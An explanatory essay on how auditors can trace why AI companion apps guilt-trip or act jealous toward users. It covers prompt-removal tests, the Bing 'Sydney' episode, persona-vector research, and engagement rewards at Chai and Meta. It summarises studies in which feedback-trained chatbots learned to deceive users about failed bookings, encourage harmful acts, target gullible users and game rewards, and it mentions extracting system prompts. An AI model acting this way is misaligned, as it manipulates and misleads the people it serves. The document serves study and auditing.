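In the second incident, the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the official system prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said, as quoted in another post by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so searched for what its maker or Musk had said. The company then added a line to the prompt calling for independent analysis. Editing a prompt can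 therefore suppress a behaviour that the prompt did not create, so people who test prompts this way may wrongly conclude that the prompt was the cause.

### The prompt-removal test

To find out whether the jealous lines in a prompt make a companion act jealous, an auditor needs the prompt, the model and control over both.

1. The auditor fixes everything except the prompt: the model version, the randomness setting, the filters, the saved memories and any selection among candidate replies. The auditor also records the full text that the software sends to the model, because parts of it may vary. The repost of Ani's prompt asks for a "happy, curious voice" in its English version and a soft, relaxed one in its Chinese version, possibly because the software filled in that line to suit the state of the relationship.
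2. The auditor writes thirty short conversations in which the user mentions someone else, such as a wife or an old friend who is coming to dinner. A few extra ones mention nobody, to check that the raters don't see jealousy everywhere.
3. The auditor prepares three prompts: the original, a copy without the jealous lines, and a neutral one that only asks for friendly conversation.
4. The model answers each of the thirty conversations ten times under each prompt, which gives 300 replies per prompt. Raters who don't know which prompt was in use mark each reply as jealous or not.
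5. The auditor compares the rates.

| Prompt (invented results) | Jealous replies out of 300 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 60% |
| Jealous lines deleted | 45 | 15% |
| Neutral | 6 | 2% |

Deleting the lines lowers the rate by 45 percentage points. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n replies, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which here is 1.96 × √(0.24/300 + 0.1275/300), or about 7 points. The effect of the lines is therefore somewhere around 38 to 52 points. The further drop from 15% to 2%, with a margin of about 4 points, belongs to the rest of the character, perhaps to the instruction to be crazy in love.

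That margin is too narrow, because the formula treats all 300 replies as independent, but ten replies to the same message tend to resemble one another. It is safer to calculate the drop separately for each of the thirty conversations and measure how much the results vary. If their standard deviation is 25 points, the margin on the average drop is roughly 2 × 25/√30, or 9 points. Adding new conversations would narrow this margin more than generating more replies to the same thirty messages, which helps only up to a limit.

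Ani's reported prompt has instructions for jealousy in two lines, for possessiveness in one of those lines, and for undivided adoration elsewhere. Any one of these might be enough to produce the behaviour, so it is better to remove them all first and then restore them one at a time. Removing an irrelevant line, such as the one about Ani's childhood dog, helps check whether editing the prompt shifts the results by itself.

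The neutral prompt also has to avoid steering the model towards or away from the behaviour being tested. If it asks the model to support the user's friendships, it could suppress jealousy that came from training, just as xAI's added line was meant to stop Grok 4 from consulting Musk's views. The auditor would then wrongly blame the original prompt for the jealousy.

Keeping the conversation before the test message identical under all three prompts isolates their effect on the next reply. But Carlos had been talking to Ani for some time before he mentioned his wife, and the prompt had presumably helped make those earlier exchanges romantic. To capture this slower effect, the auditor would run a second version in which a simulated user chats at length under each prompt before mentioning anyone else. The results will be noisier because each conversation will develop differently, but they will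 be closer to what a regular user would see.

### Characters that users write

xAI wrote Ani. Smaller companies that allow intimate content usually let users create the characters, as Conger notes. In the case of Character.ai's "possessive boyfriend", which Knox and colleagues mention, a user wrote the name and probably the description. The company supplied the model, the template that wraps the description in further instructions, and the ranking that decides which characters people see first.

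Even the wording of the jealousy has more than one source. The essay *Alignment fine tuning is character writing* argues that a base model told to adopt a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes. This may be less true of companion models, which have had further training. Still, when a user types little more than "possessive boyfriend", the model has to invent everything the boyfriend does.

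The company can also influence what creators write. In a 2025 Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished, Parmy Olson describes how Chai encourages its thousands of bot makers to design bots that keep users hooked, for which they win digital coins. Under such a scheme, bots can guilt-trip users without Chai writing any of the lines, because if guilt keeps users hooked, some creators will discover this and others will copy them.

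Ranking can also have a large effect. Suppose one character in twenty on a platform is possessive, but the app's front page directs 40% of chats to those characters. Users will meet possessive characters eight times as often as if they picked at random, even though the company wrote none of them. De Freitas and colleagues tested popular characters, so Character.ai's rate in their farewell audit reflects the creators' writing, the company's model and the ranking. Repeating the audit on characters drawn at random from the whole catalogue would show how much the ranking adds.

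Changes to the company's other layers can alter how a character behaves even if its description stays the same. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* describes Character.ai users who complained that their bots had suddenly become curt and stopped responding to romantic role-play. The company denied making "major changes". Nobody measured the bots' behaviour before and after, and users who discuss a change in a forum may start to see it everywhere. But if the users were right, many characters written by different people changed at about the same time, probably because of something they share.

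### Text that a designer fixed in advance

Some of the pressure in a companion app doesn't come from a language model. Olson notes that Character.ai's characters ping users to come back to the app. Ani's users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams, according to online guides that Conger cites, and unlock more explicit content at higher levels. An account-deletion screen might show a sad face and a line about how much the companion will miss the user. Anyone tracing manipulative behaviour needs to treat such features separately from the companion's own pleading.

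If a notification has fixed wording, someone wrote it, and the company's software sends it to everyone who meets some condition, such as not opening the app for three days. Investigators don't need to estimate how often a model produces the message or examine the model's training. The company's code will contain the wording, probably with a record of who added it. The purpose may also be easier to infer, because a message sent only to people who have stopped using the app has little use except to bring them back.

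An outsider can often tell fixed text from generated text by opening several accounts and leaving them idle for the same length of time. If all the accounts receive the same sentence with only the names changed, it came from a template. If the messages differ and refer to earlier chats, a model probably wrote them, although a person still decided that they would be sent, and when. The same check works for goodbyes. If an app answers fifty of them with the same three sentences, it is more likely that the lines were written in advance than that a model happened to repeat itself.

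Giving users points for long chats can make an audit of the model's behaviour harder to interpret. If users of the companion Ani stay longer after a jealous outburst, they may be reacting to the jealousy or collecting points. An experiment would have to switch the points off to separate these explanations.

### What an outsider can do without the prompt

On a platform with user-written characters, a researcher without access to the company's systems can create two characters, one with a bland description and one with the same description plus a jealous sentence, and send both the same messages. The difference between their replies shows the effect of such a sentence on that platform. The rate of jealous replies from the bland character shows how much jealousy comes from the company's hidden prompt and model combined, but not how much comes from each.

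Ani's leaked prompt allows another experiment. According to Olson's column, Ani runs on Grok 4, so a researcher with paid access to that model could test the published prompt with and without the lines about jealousy. A large drop in jealous replies when those lines are removed would show that they are enough to make Grok 4 give such replies. The result would be weaker evidence about the app, which may have used a differently trained version of the model and certainly ran it alongside other software.

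Timing can also help identify a prompt as the cause. Lucas Hansen, who co-founded the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, two computer scientists gave similar reasons for suspecting the prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and xAI essentially confirmed it. If a companion turns clingy overnight, the company has probably introduced a new prompt, filter or selection rule, or swapped in another model without announcing it. A researcher who sends the same fifty messages every day can date the change precisely but can't tell from timing alone which of these caused it.

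Asking a companion for its instructions is quick but unreliable, because a model can make up plausible ones as easily as it writes anything else. During the "white genocide" incident, Grok responded to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci with a claim that someone had changed its prompt and a purported copy of the altered text. The claim about the change was apparently correct, but Platformer warned readers not to trust Grok's account because chatbots make things up.

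Text that a model recites accurately can also mislead. Willison describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to recite a document that was not in its system prompt and had apparently entered the model during training. An auditor who mistook that document for the prompt would have wrongly blamed the system prompt. Asking repeatedly in fresh conversations helps identify some invented text, which tends to vary, but memorised text comes back the same each time. Ani's prompt has been on the public web since July 2025, so later models may be able to recite it even if it is not in their own prompts. Other models refuse to recite their prompts, as Willison found Kimi K3 did in July 2026. A companion may also answer in character. If asked why it was jealous, it may well reply that it was hurt.

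A system prompt recited by a chatbot is best treated as a lead to check against the app's code or the company's records, which a court or regulator may be able to obtain. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok's system prompt is central to a British lawmaker's claim against xAI. For a companion like Ani, the most useful record would be the prompt's full edit history, with the date and author of every change, because an auditor could rerun the test on each version and see which edit introduced the jealous behaviour.

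## Behaviour learned from human text

An AI companion can guilt-trip people even if its instructions never mention guilt and it was never rewarded for doing so. Imitating the pleading lovers in fiction, forums and role-play logs might be enough to produce this behaviour.

### How prediction produces a pleading partner

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pretrained model to an author who must understand a story's characters to continue it. In one example, the model writes part of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them knows and wants. Continuing a chat between lovers takes the same skill. If one is about to leave, the likely next line depends on what sort of person the other is.

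The text rarely settles that, so the prediction is in effect an average over the possibilities:

P(plea | chat so far) = Σ P(type of partner | chat so far) × P(plea | type of partner)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat so far has a 90% chance of coming from an easygoing partner and a 10% chance of coming from an anxious one. The easygoing partner pleads at 2% of goodbyes and the anxious one at 60%, so the chance of a plea is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 8%. Now suppose the companion has already written "You didn't text me all day", which an anxious partner is ten times as likely to write. The odds of an anxious partner rise from 1:9 to 10:9, and the chance of a plea rises to about 33%. Real models only approximate this calculation, but the example shows how one needy line makes the next more likely.

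A system prompt that sets up a romance makes the model more likely to write like a lover than like a shop assistant or an encyclopedia writer, even before the conversation starts. The user's own messages also affect how it writes. For example, people say "Don't be mad, but I have to go" to partners who get mad, so that message makes an angry reply more likely.

Marks and colleagues, who write about general-purpose assistants, argue that later training mostly selects and refines one default character from this repertoire. They cite work by Lu and others in which emotional conversations moved models away from that default. Companion users often have such conversations. The default character in a companion app is also already a friend or lover, so the model could presumably shift easily into playing a pleading partner. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

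Some of the evidence suggests that imitation can be roughly recognised by details that no instruction or reward would favour. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Likewise, if a companion begs not to be left alone in a cold apartment, the apartment probably comes from a human character in its training text. Imitation helps to explain the wording of the plea, but not how often the app produces one.

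### The Bing chatbot's declaration of love

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was not marketed as a companion, is a useful historical case. On Valentine's Day 2023, while Microsoft was testing it with a small group, Kevin Roose of the New York Times chatted with it for two hours. In his account, reprinted in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), Roose describes asking about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide. After about an hour, the chatbot told him that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. He answered that he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but it kept returning to love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him advice and links, then went back to asking whether he liked it.

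The chatbot was probably not instructed to declare love. Warren reports in *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* that users had extracted the chatbot's rules and that Microsoft confirmed they were genuine. The rules, which BGR reprinted, describe a search tool. The closest they come to giving it a personality is asking for replies that are "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". Like Grok's instruction to "keep it engaging", such a line might have some effect, but it is very different from an instruction to tell a man to leave his wife.

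A year later, Roose wrote in his column *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the model was an early version of GPT-4. *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, Engadget's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against integrating the model without further training. A model with less training after pretraining would be closer to a raw text predictor, which fits the imitation explanation. But the summary doesn't specify what training was missing.

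The length and mood of the conversation probably mattered too. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that chats of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model and that it sometimes reflected the user's tone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had confessed its love. Roose guessed that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies might have made an unhinged answer more likely.

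Both guesses could be right, since one concerns what the model had learned and the other what triggered the behaviour. To separate them, someone would have to replay the full transcript, published by the New York Times, on the same model, then repeat the test without the questions about the shadow self and again on the base model. Outsiders can't do this because Microsoft withdrew that version of the chatbot. Public accounts also don't show whether human raters favoured emotional replies at any point in its training. Imitation triggered by a long and strange conversation is the most plausible explanation for Sydney's declarations of love, but it is still a guess.

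### Trait directions early in pretraining

If models pick up character traits by imitation, signs of those traits should be present in a model before any fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in two open models, using released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They studied seventeen checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and fifteen of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different mix of text.

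At each checkpoint, the model continued short texts about a man called Alex. Each text described Alex as, for example, malicious or kind, and might then begin "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. They computed a persona vector for the trait from the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of text. They then tested the vector by steering, which means adding it to the model's activity, while the model wrote about something neutral, and measured how much the trait score rose.

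In OLMo-3, steering worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The vectors may have formed even sooner, but the model couldn't write well enough to be tested at earlier checkpoints. In Apertus, they were present at the earliest released checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through. The evil trait reached full strength almost at once, while humour was still hard to steer at the end of OLMo-3's pretraining. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the steering probably wasn't just a result of the vectors' size.

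The directions then changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared each early vector with the final one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity began at about 0.3 and rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions score close to 0, so 0.3 is a real resemblance, but the early vector is still far from the final one. In both models, the evil continuations also became more sadistic as pretraining went on.

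The early vectors still steered the finished OLMo-3 chat model, and vectors from later checkpoints did so more strongly. In Apertus, however, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the finished model. In OLMo-3's later training, supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite vector. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened mainly during the next stage, DPO, and the final round of reinforcement learning changed little.

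Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". The word "only" is misleading for a companion, since users notice how strongly a trait is expressed. Their evidence supports the claim that usable directions for these traits exist early and mostly survive later training. It doesn't connect the traits to particular kinds of text, because they never varied the training text, which they name as a next step.

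The four traits do not include jealousy or neediness. The closest match is a facet of evil called threatened egotism, which means attacking people after being challenged, and it was rare in the models' continuations. The sycophantic Alex, who has "an almost pathological compulsion to please", is needy in a sense, but he shows it by agreeing with everyone. Neither resembles a partner who resents a friend or begs someone to stay. A jealousy vector could plausibly form early, since human writing about love contains plenty of jealousy, but humour is also a familiar trait and it developed slowly.

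### Sampling the base model

A simpler test is to have the base model write the companion's lines. An auditor prepares chats formatted as scripts, with a name before each line, and ends each one just after the user says goodbye. The base model writes the next line several hundred times, and raters count the guilt trips as they would for the finished app. The auditor needs the base model that the companion was built from. Anyone can download it for many open models, but a company that trains its own model would have to supply it.

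The layout of the prompt can greatly change the result. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil from OLMo-3 with character descriptions, 72% of the generated pairs passed their filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. The vectors from the three formats also differed, with cosine similarities below 0.5. A base model that seldom pleads in a bare script might therefore plead often in a scene from a novel, so an auditor should try several layouts and report each rate separately. The auditor should also vary the relationship between the speakers, because the same goodbye could end a chat between friends, a couple, or a customer and a helpdesk.

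Suppose the base model pleads in 25% of scripts between lovers and 1% of helpdesk scripts. If the finished companion, given the same romantic scripts, also pleads at 25% of goodbyes, imitation is enough to explain its behaviour. A rate of 60% would mean that something later had raised it, and 3% would mean that something had lowered it. Equal rates are not conclusive, because fine-tuning could have reduced the pleading and a reward could then have restored it. Testing intermediate checkpoints would reveal this.

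A base model could also have learned to plead from chatbot output rather than from human lovers. The web contains a lot of this output, and Marks and colleagues suggest that emotional expressions in new assistants may mimic those of earlier ones. Replika users, for example, have been posting their chats for years. If those posts entered a pretraining corpus, a new model could have learned to be clingy from an older companion, which might itself have become clingy because of a reward signal.

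### Searching the corpus for a matching passage

An investigator who has the training text can search it for the companion's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the fine-tuning data, in about four and a half seconds per reply.

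The tool is fast because its makers sorted every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the words that follow it, as in a dictionary. This lets a program find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. For each point in a reply, the program finds the longest stretch of words starting there that appears verbatim in the corpus. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, and the number it keeps is at most 5% of the number of tokens in the reply. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. In one demonstration, the tool matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits.

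Liu and colleagues warn that the matched documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output. A common plea may occur in thousands of documents, of which OLMoTrace shows ten at random, and the model would probably have written the same words without having been trained on those ten. OLMoTrace may not show a short plea such as "please don't go" at all, because its filter selects for longer phrases with unusual words. It also merges overlapping matches, which can produce a highlighted passage that never occurs as a whole in the corpus. *SimpleTrace*, a similar tool in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), omits this step.

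The words that match training data may also not be the manipulative ones. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Part of that gap must be because decisions are short. But the same problem could occur with a companion's reply, where OLMoTrace might match "I had such a lovely time tonight" but not the guilt trip after it.

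Finding no match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name broke the match into fragments. A companion that inserts the user's name and job into a line from a novel would cause the same failure.

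Counting patterns in a corpus is more useful than searching it for a single source. An investigator could collect many dialogues in which one speaker says "I have to go" and record how often the other pleads. If lovers in the corpus plead about as often as the base model does, imitation becomes more credible. That would still be a correlation, and similar wording is a poor guide to cause. In a grammar experiment reported in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained small models after removing 60,000 sentences chosen in one of two ways. Removing sentences that a statistical method had picked out as influential did more damage than removing those that shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences.

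### Retraining without the suspect text

Retraining a model without certain text is the closest thing to a direct test of whether that text caused a behaviour. A model with no pretraining couldn't produce language, so researchers have to compare models trained on two versions of the corpus. The most careful experiments concern grammar, where researchers can define exactly what they have removed.

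Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually comes before a plural. They trained models on a corpus of 100 million words, then trained new ones after deleting all 2,448 sentences in which they had detected the pattern. They repeated other sentences to keep the amount of training equal. A model passed a test item only if it rated the correct phrase above four garbled versions, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 47%, which was still well above chance even though the new models had seen few, if any, examples of the pattern.

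The models had apparently worked it out from related phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also removed sentences such as "a few days is all we need", which likewise treat a plural as a single thing, the models did worse. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) similarly found that filtering out whole constructions had little effect on models' judgements of grammar. Dai and colleagues then measured how much this indirect evidence matters. For each of fifteen grammatical patterns, they kept the direct examples and removed the 60,000 most influential other sentences. In every case, accuracy fell further than after removing similar sentences at random, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

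But deleting direct examples sometimes works. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the earlier studies used. In the larger models, removing the direct examples lowered accuracy on three of four patterns to about the level of guessing or below. One of the three was the use of words like "anymore", which usually need a negative. In the model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, accuracy on these words fell from 73% to 46%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers had chosen patterns that seemed to depend on specific examples, and they trained each model only once. When they instead removed sentences supporting particular facts, accuracy dropped by only 3 to 4 points. They also cite a study by Oba and others in which models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

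So the effect of deleting examples of a behaviour depends on how much other text in the corpus could teach it. For jealousy, there is probably a lot. Deleting every line of jealous dialogue would still leave agony-aunt columns, song lyrics, psychology articles about insecure attachment and novels that describe a jealous husband without quoting him. A description can be enough for a model to learn a behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this. The grammar experiments used small models and can't be used to estimate a rate for companions, but they give good reason to expect that a model could still act jealous after such a deletion.

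To test whether jealous dialogue in the pretraining data leads a companion to write jealous replies, researchers could remove that dialogue and retrain the model. A classifier could flag the passages, people could check a sample for any it missed, and other text would replace what was removed. A control model would lose an equal amount of romantic dialogue without jealousy, because a model trained on fewer love scenes may write worse ones. If jealous replies then fell by more than in the control, the deleted text had contributed. If they didn't, the deleted text might still have been enough to cause them, because the remaining text could have produced the same replies by itself. Filtering the fine-tuning dialogues instead takes much less computation than repeating pretraining, and is relevant where a company has fine-tuned on fiction, as Chai's engineers describe doing with novels.

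Researchers can also add text to a pretraining corpus. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and others (2026) found that extra descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, while extra descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better. The study was not about companions, but it is more relevant to them than the grammar experiments because it shows that pretraining text can change how a finished assistant behaves. Researchers could repeat it with stories about AI companions that try to keep users from leaving and stories about companions that let them go.

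### Why a capacity is not a default

Almost any large base model can write as a jealous lover when prompted, but it may rarely do so otherwise. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results, the final OLMo-3 base model readily wrote evil continuations when given a description of a malicious character named Alex. On neutral prompts without steering, its average score for evil was below 2 out of 100.

Bing's chatbot shows the same gap between what a model can write and what users see. Roose writes that after his column appeared, Microsoft added new guardrails and Sydney's outbursts stopped. Microsoft probably didn't repeat pretraining to do this, so the underlying model could presumably still have written a declaration of love, but changes to other layers kept users from seeing one.

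A company that blames internet text for its companion's guilt trips may be right about where the words came from, but it may still have caused the behaviour by choosing a needy character or rewarding needy replies. Comparing the base model with the product in the same romantic setting would help separate these causes. PolyBuzz, for example, responded manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes. If its base model did so 20% of the time (a hypothetical figure), something after pretraining would have to account for the other 39 percentage points.

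## Behaviour selected by engagement and approval rewards

If a companion pleads more often than its base model, a reward signal may have caused the increase, even if the developer never wanted it to plead.

### Chai's pipeline in 2023

Chai has the most fully documented engagement reward of any companion company. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how its app worked at the time. The app's language model, GPT-J, is long out of date, but the paper gives details that companion companies usually keep private.

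The engineers first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. Next, they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would engage the user. Its training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. Chai had recorded how many more messages the user sent after that reply and whether they asked for a different one, so nobody had to read and judge the replies. Finally, the app used best-of-N selection, which means it chose the reply the reward model scored highest from a set of candidates, normally four.

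Chai evaluated the system with A/B tests, randomly assigning users to different versions of the app and comparing what they did. The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and an increase of more than 30% in retention, the share of new users still using the app after thirty days. The exact figures need some caution, because the largest gain in conversation length in the paper's tables is 51%, and the text still has "X%" in places where a number should be. But the direction is clear, since repeated tests on large groups of users found longer conversations with the reward model than without it.

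### When an angry reply counts as success

The reward model learned from a simple rule. In a conversation with T chatbot replies, the label for reply number i is

y = 1 if i ≤ T − K, and y = 0 otherwise

where K is the number of messages the user must send after a reply for it to count as engaging. (The formula printed in the paper gives one reply both labels, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.) When K is 1, any further message from the user makes the reply a success.

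Suppose a user says they have to go and the companion answers, "You're leaving already?" The user replies, "Yes, I just told you that." The companion then says good night and the user closes the app. With K at 1, the guilt trip is labelled 1 and the polite good night is labelled 0, because the label depends only on whether the user replied, not on what they wrote. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, some participants answered a companion that described grabbing their arm with "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?" Either reply would have earned the companion's message a label of 1. The warm farewell would usually have been labelled 0, because most people who received it left without replying.

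Chai's engineers got better results with K set to 2, which means a reply counts only if the user sends at least two more messages. A later version of their reward model used that setting. It excludes replies that draw a single angry retort but still rewards a good hook. In the farewell experiment, the "one more thing" hook drew more than three further messages on average, and the plea not to leave drew fewer than one. If real users behave similarly, raising K would shift the reward from pleas towards suspenseful hooks.

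Chai also tried a label that counted a reply as good if the user didn't press the button to request a different one. In a thirty-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared reward models trained on each label and on both together.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
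| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The well-known 30% gain in retention therefore came from the combined label. Rewarding continuation alone produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Perhaps some of the replies that kept people talking also annoyed them, as guilt trips probably would, but the paper didn't examine their content. An auditor who hears that a company "optimised for engagement" should ask for the exact label, since the three labels could favour quite different replies to a goodbye.

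### The arithmetic of selection

If a fraction p of candidates contain a guilt trip and the reward model always prefers those, the user sees a guilt trip whenever at least one of the n candidates has one:

share shown = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, with four candidates and 56% with sixteen. Chai tested sixteen candidates and found that conversations were about 14% longer than with four. But doubling the number of candidates doubles the computation required, and the engineers found that each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%, so they kept to four.

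A reward model that always prefers guilt trips is an extreme case. The middle column of the table is based on a weaker assumption, that each guilt-tripping candidate is three times as likely to be ranked first as each plain one. It would then win three out of four head-to-head comparisons against a plain one.

| Candidates per reply | Guilt trips always win | Guilt trips win 3 in 4 contests | No preference |
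|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 5% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 12.4% | 5% |

Selection can also make guilt trips rarer. If the reward model always ranks replies with guilt trips last, a user sees one only when all four candidate replies contain one, which happens about six times in a million.

The best counter-evidence comes from the farewell audit, in which Chai responded manipulatively to 13.5% of goodbyes, the lowest rate of the five apps that did so at all. If Chai was still choosing among four candidate replies, only 3.6% of candidates could have been manipulative, with a reward model that always selected one when it was available. The share could equally have been 13.5% if the reward model scored manipulative replies no differently from others, or more if it penalised them. The audit recorded only the replies that Chai sent, so it can't distinguish these cases.

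The audit also came two years after the paper, and Chai may have replaced every part of the system by then. The programming interface the researchers used may have selected replies differently from the app. Even so, the result is evidence against the simple theory that training for engagement makes companions manipulative.

### Rewards that change the model

Chai's selection did not change the language model's weights, but Meta has used similar signals to train the model itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers openly aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after launch did so in week-long A/B tests.

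Most of the reward came from paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used it to help choose which candidate replies would become training examples for the next version. The preference for engaging replies therefore ends up in the weights, so nobody can switch it off as they could Chai's selection step.

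The team decided against using such predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning because they invited reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its makers didn't want. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where compliments and good wishes are common, so a reward model trained on thumbs learned to give higher scores to flattery. Even the main reward could be misleading. The reward model for user traffic rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually good result, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

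*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by another Meta team, reports the closest thing to a controlled experiment on how a reward affects goodbyes. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI assistant would tap a heart on a reply. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much this reward counted alongside helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

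| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The assistant said goodbye more often as the weight on hearts increased. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. This happened because users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly answered "Bye!" to a user who was typing gibberish.

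An approval reward thus made the model more likely to end conversations, the opposite of clingy behaviour. Meta AI is a general assistant, but hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so a companion trained this way might well change in the same direction. Whether user feedback makes a companion clingy seems to depend on which user action the company counts and when people tend to take it.

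### Training on simulated users

Unlike these company studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for manipulation. It used simulated users so that nobody would be harmed. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated Llama's answers.

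The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a direct method of preference training. Unlike DPO, KTO can use separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the form in which companies usually receive feedback. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, and the researchers trained it again on the results. They did this in four settings.

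| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
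| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

At first, the model behaved well almost everywhere, though it already tended to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

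The finding most relevant to companions is that the model learned to single out users who rewarded harmful encouragement. In the therapy setting, the researchers divided users into "gameable" ones, who gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, and others, who didn't. The gameable users' background descriptions also made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

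If companion models learn to target users in this way, an audit could easily miss it. The simulated user in the farewell audit showed no particular sign of dependence. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four of them. An auditor could look for targeting by writing pairs of test users who send the same goodbye but differ in how isolated or attached they seem, then comparing the companion's replies within each pair.

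Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. One was to add examples of safe behaviour to each round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could have made the model look safer than it was.

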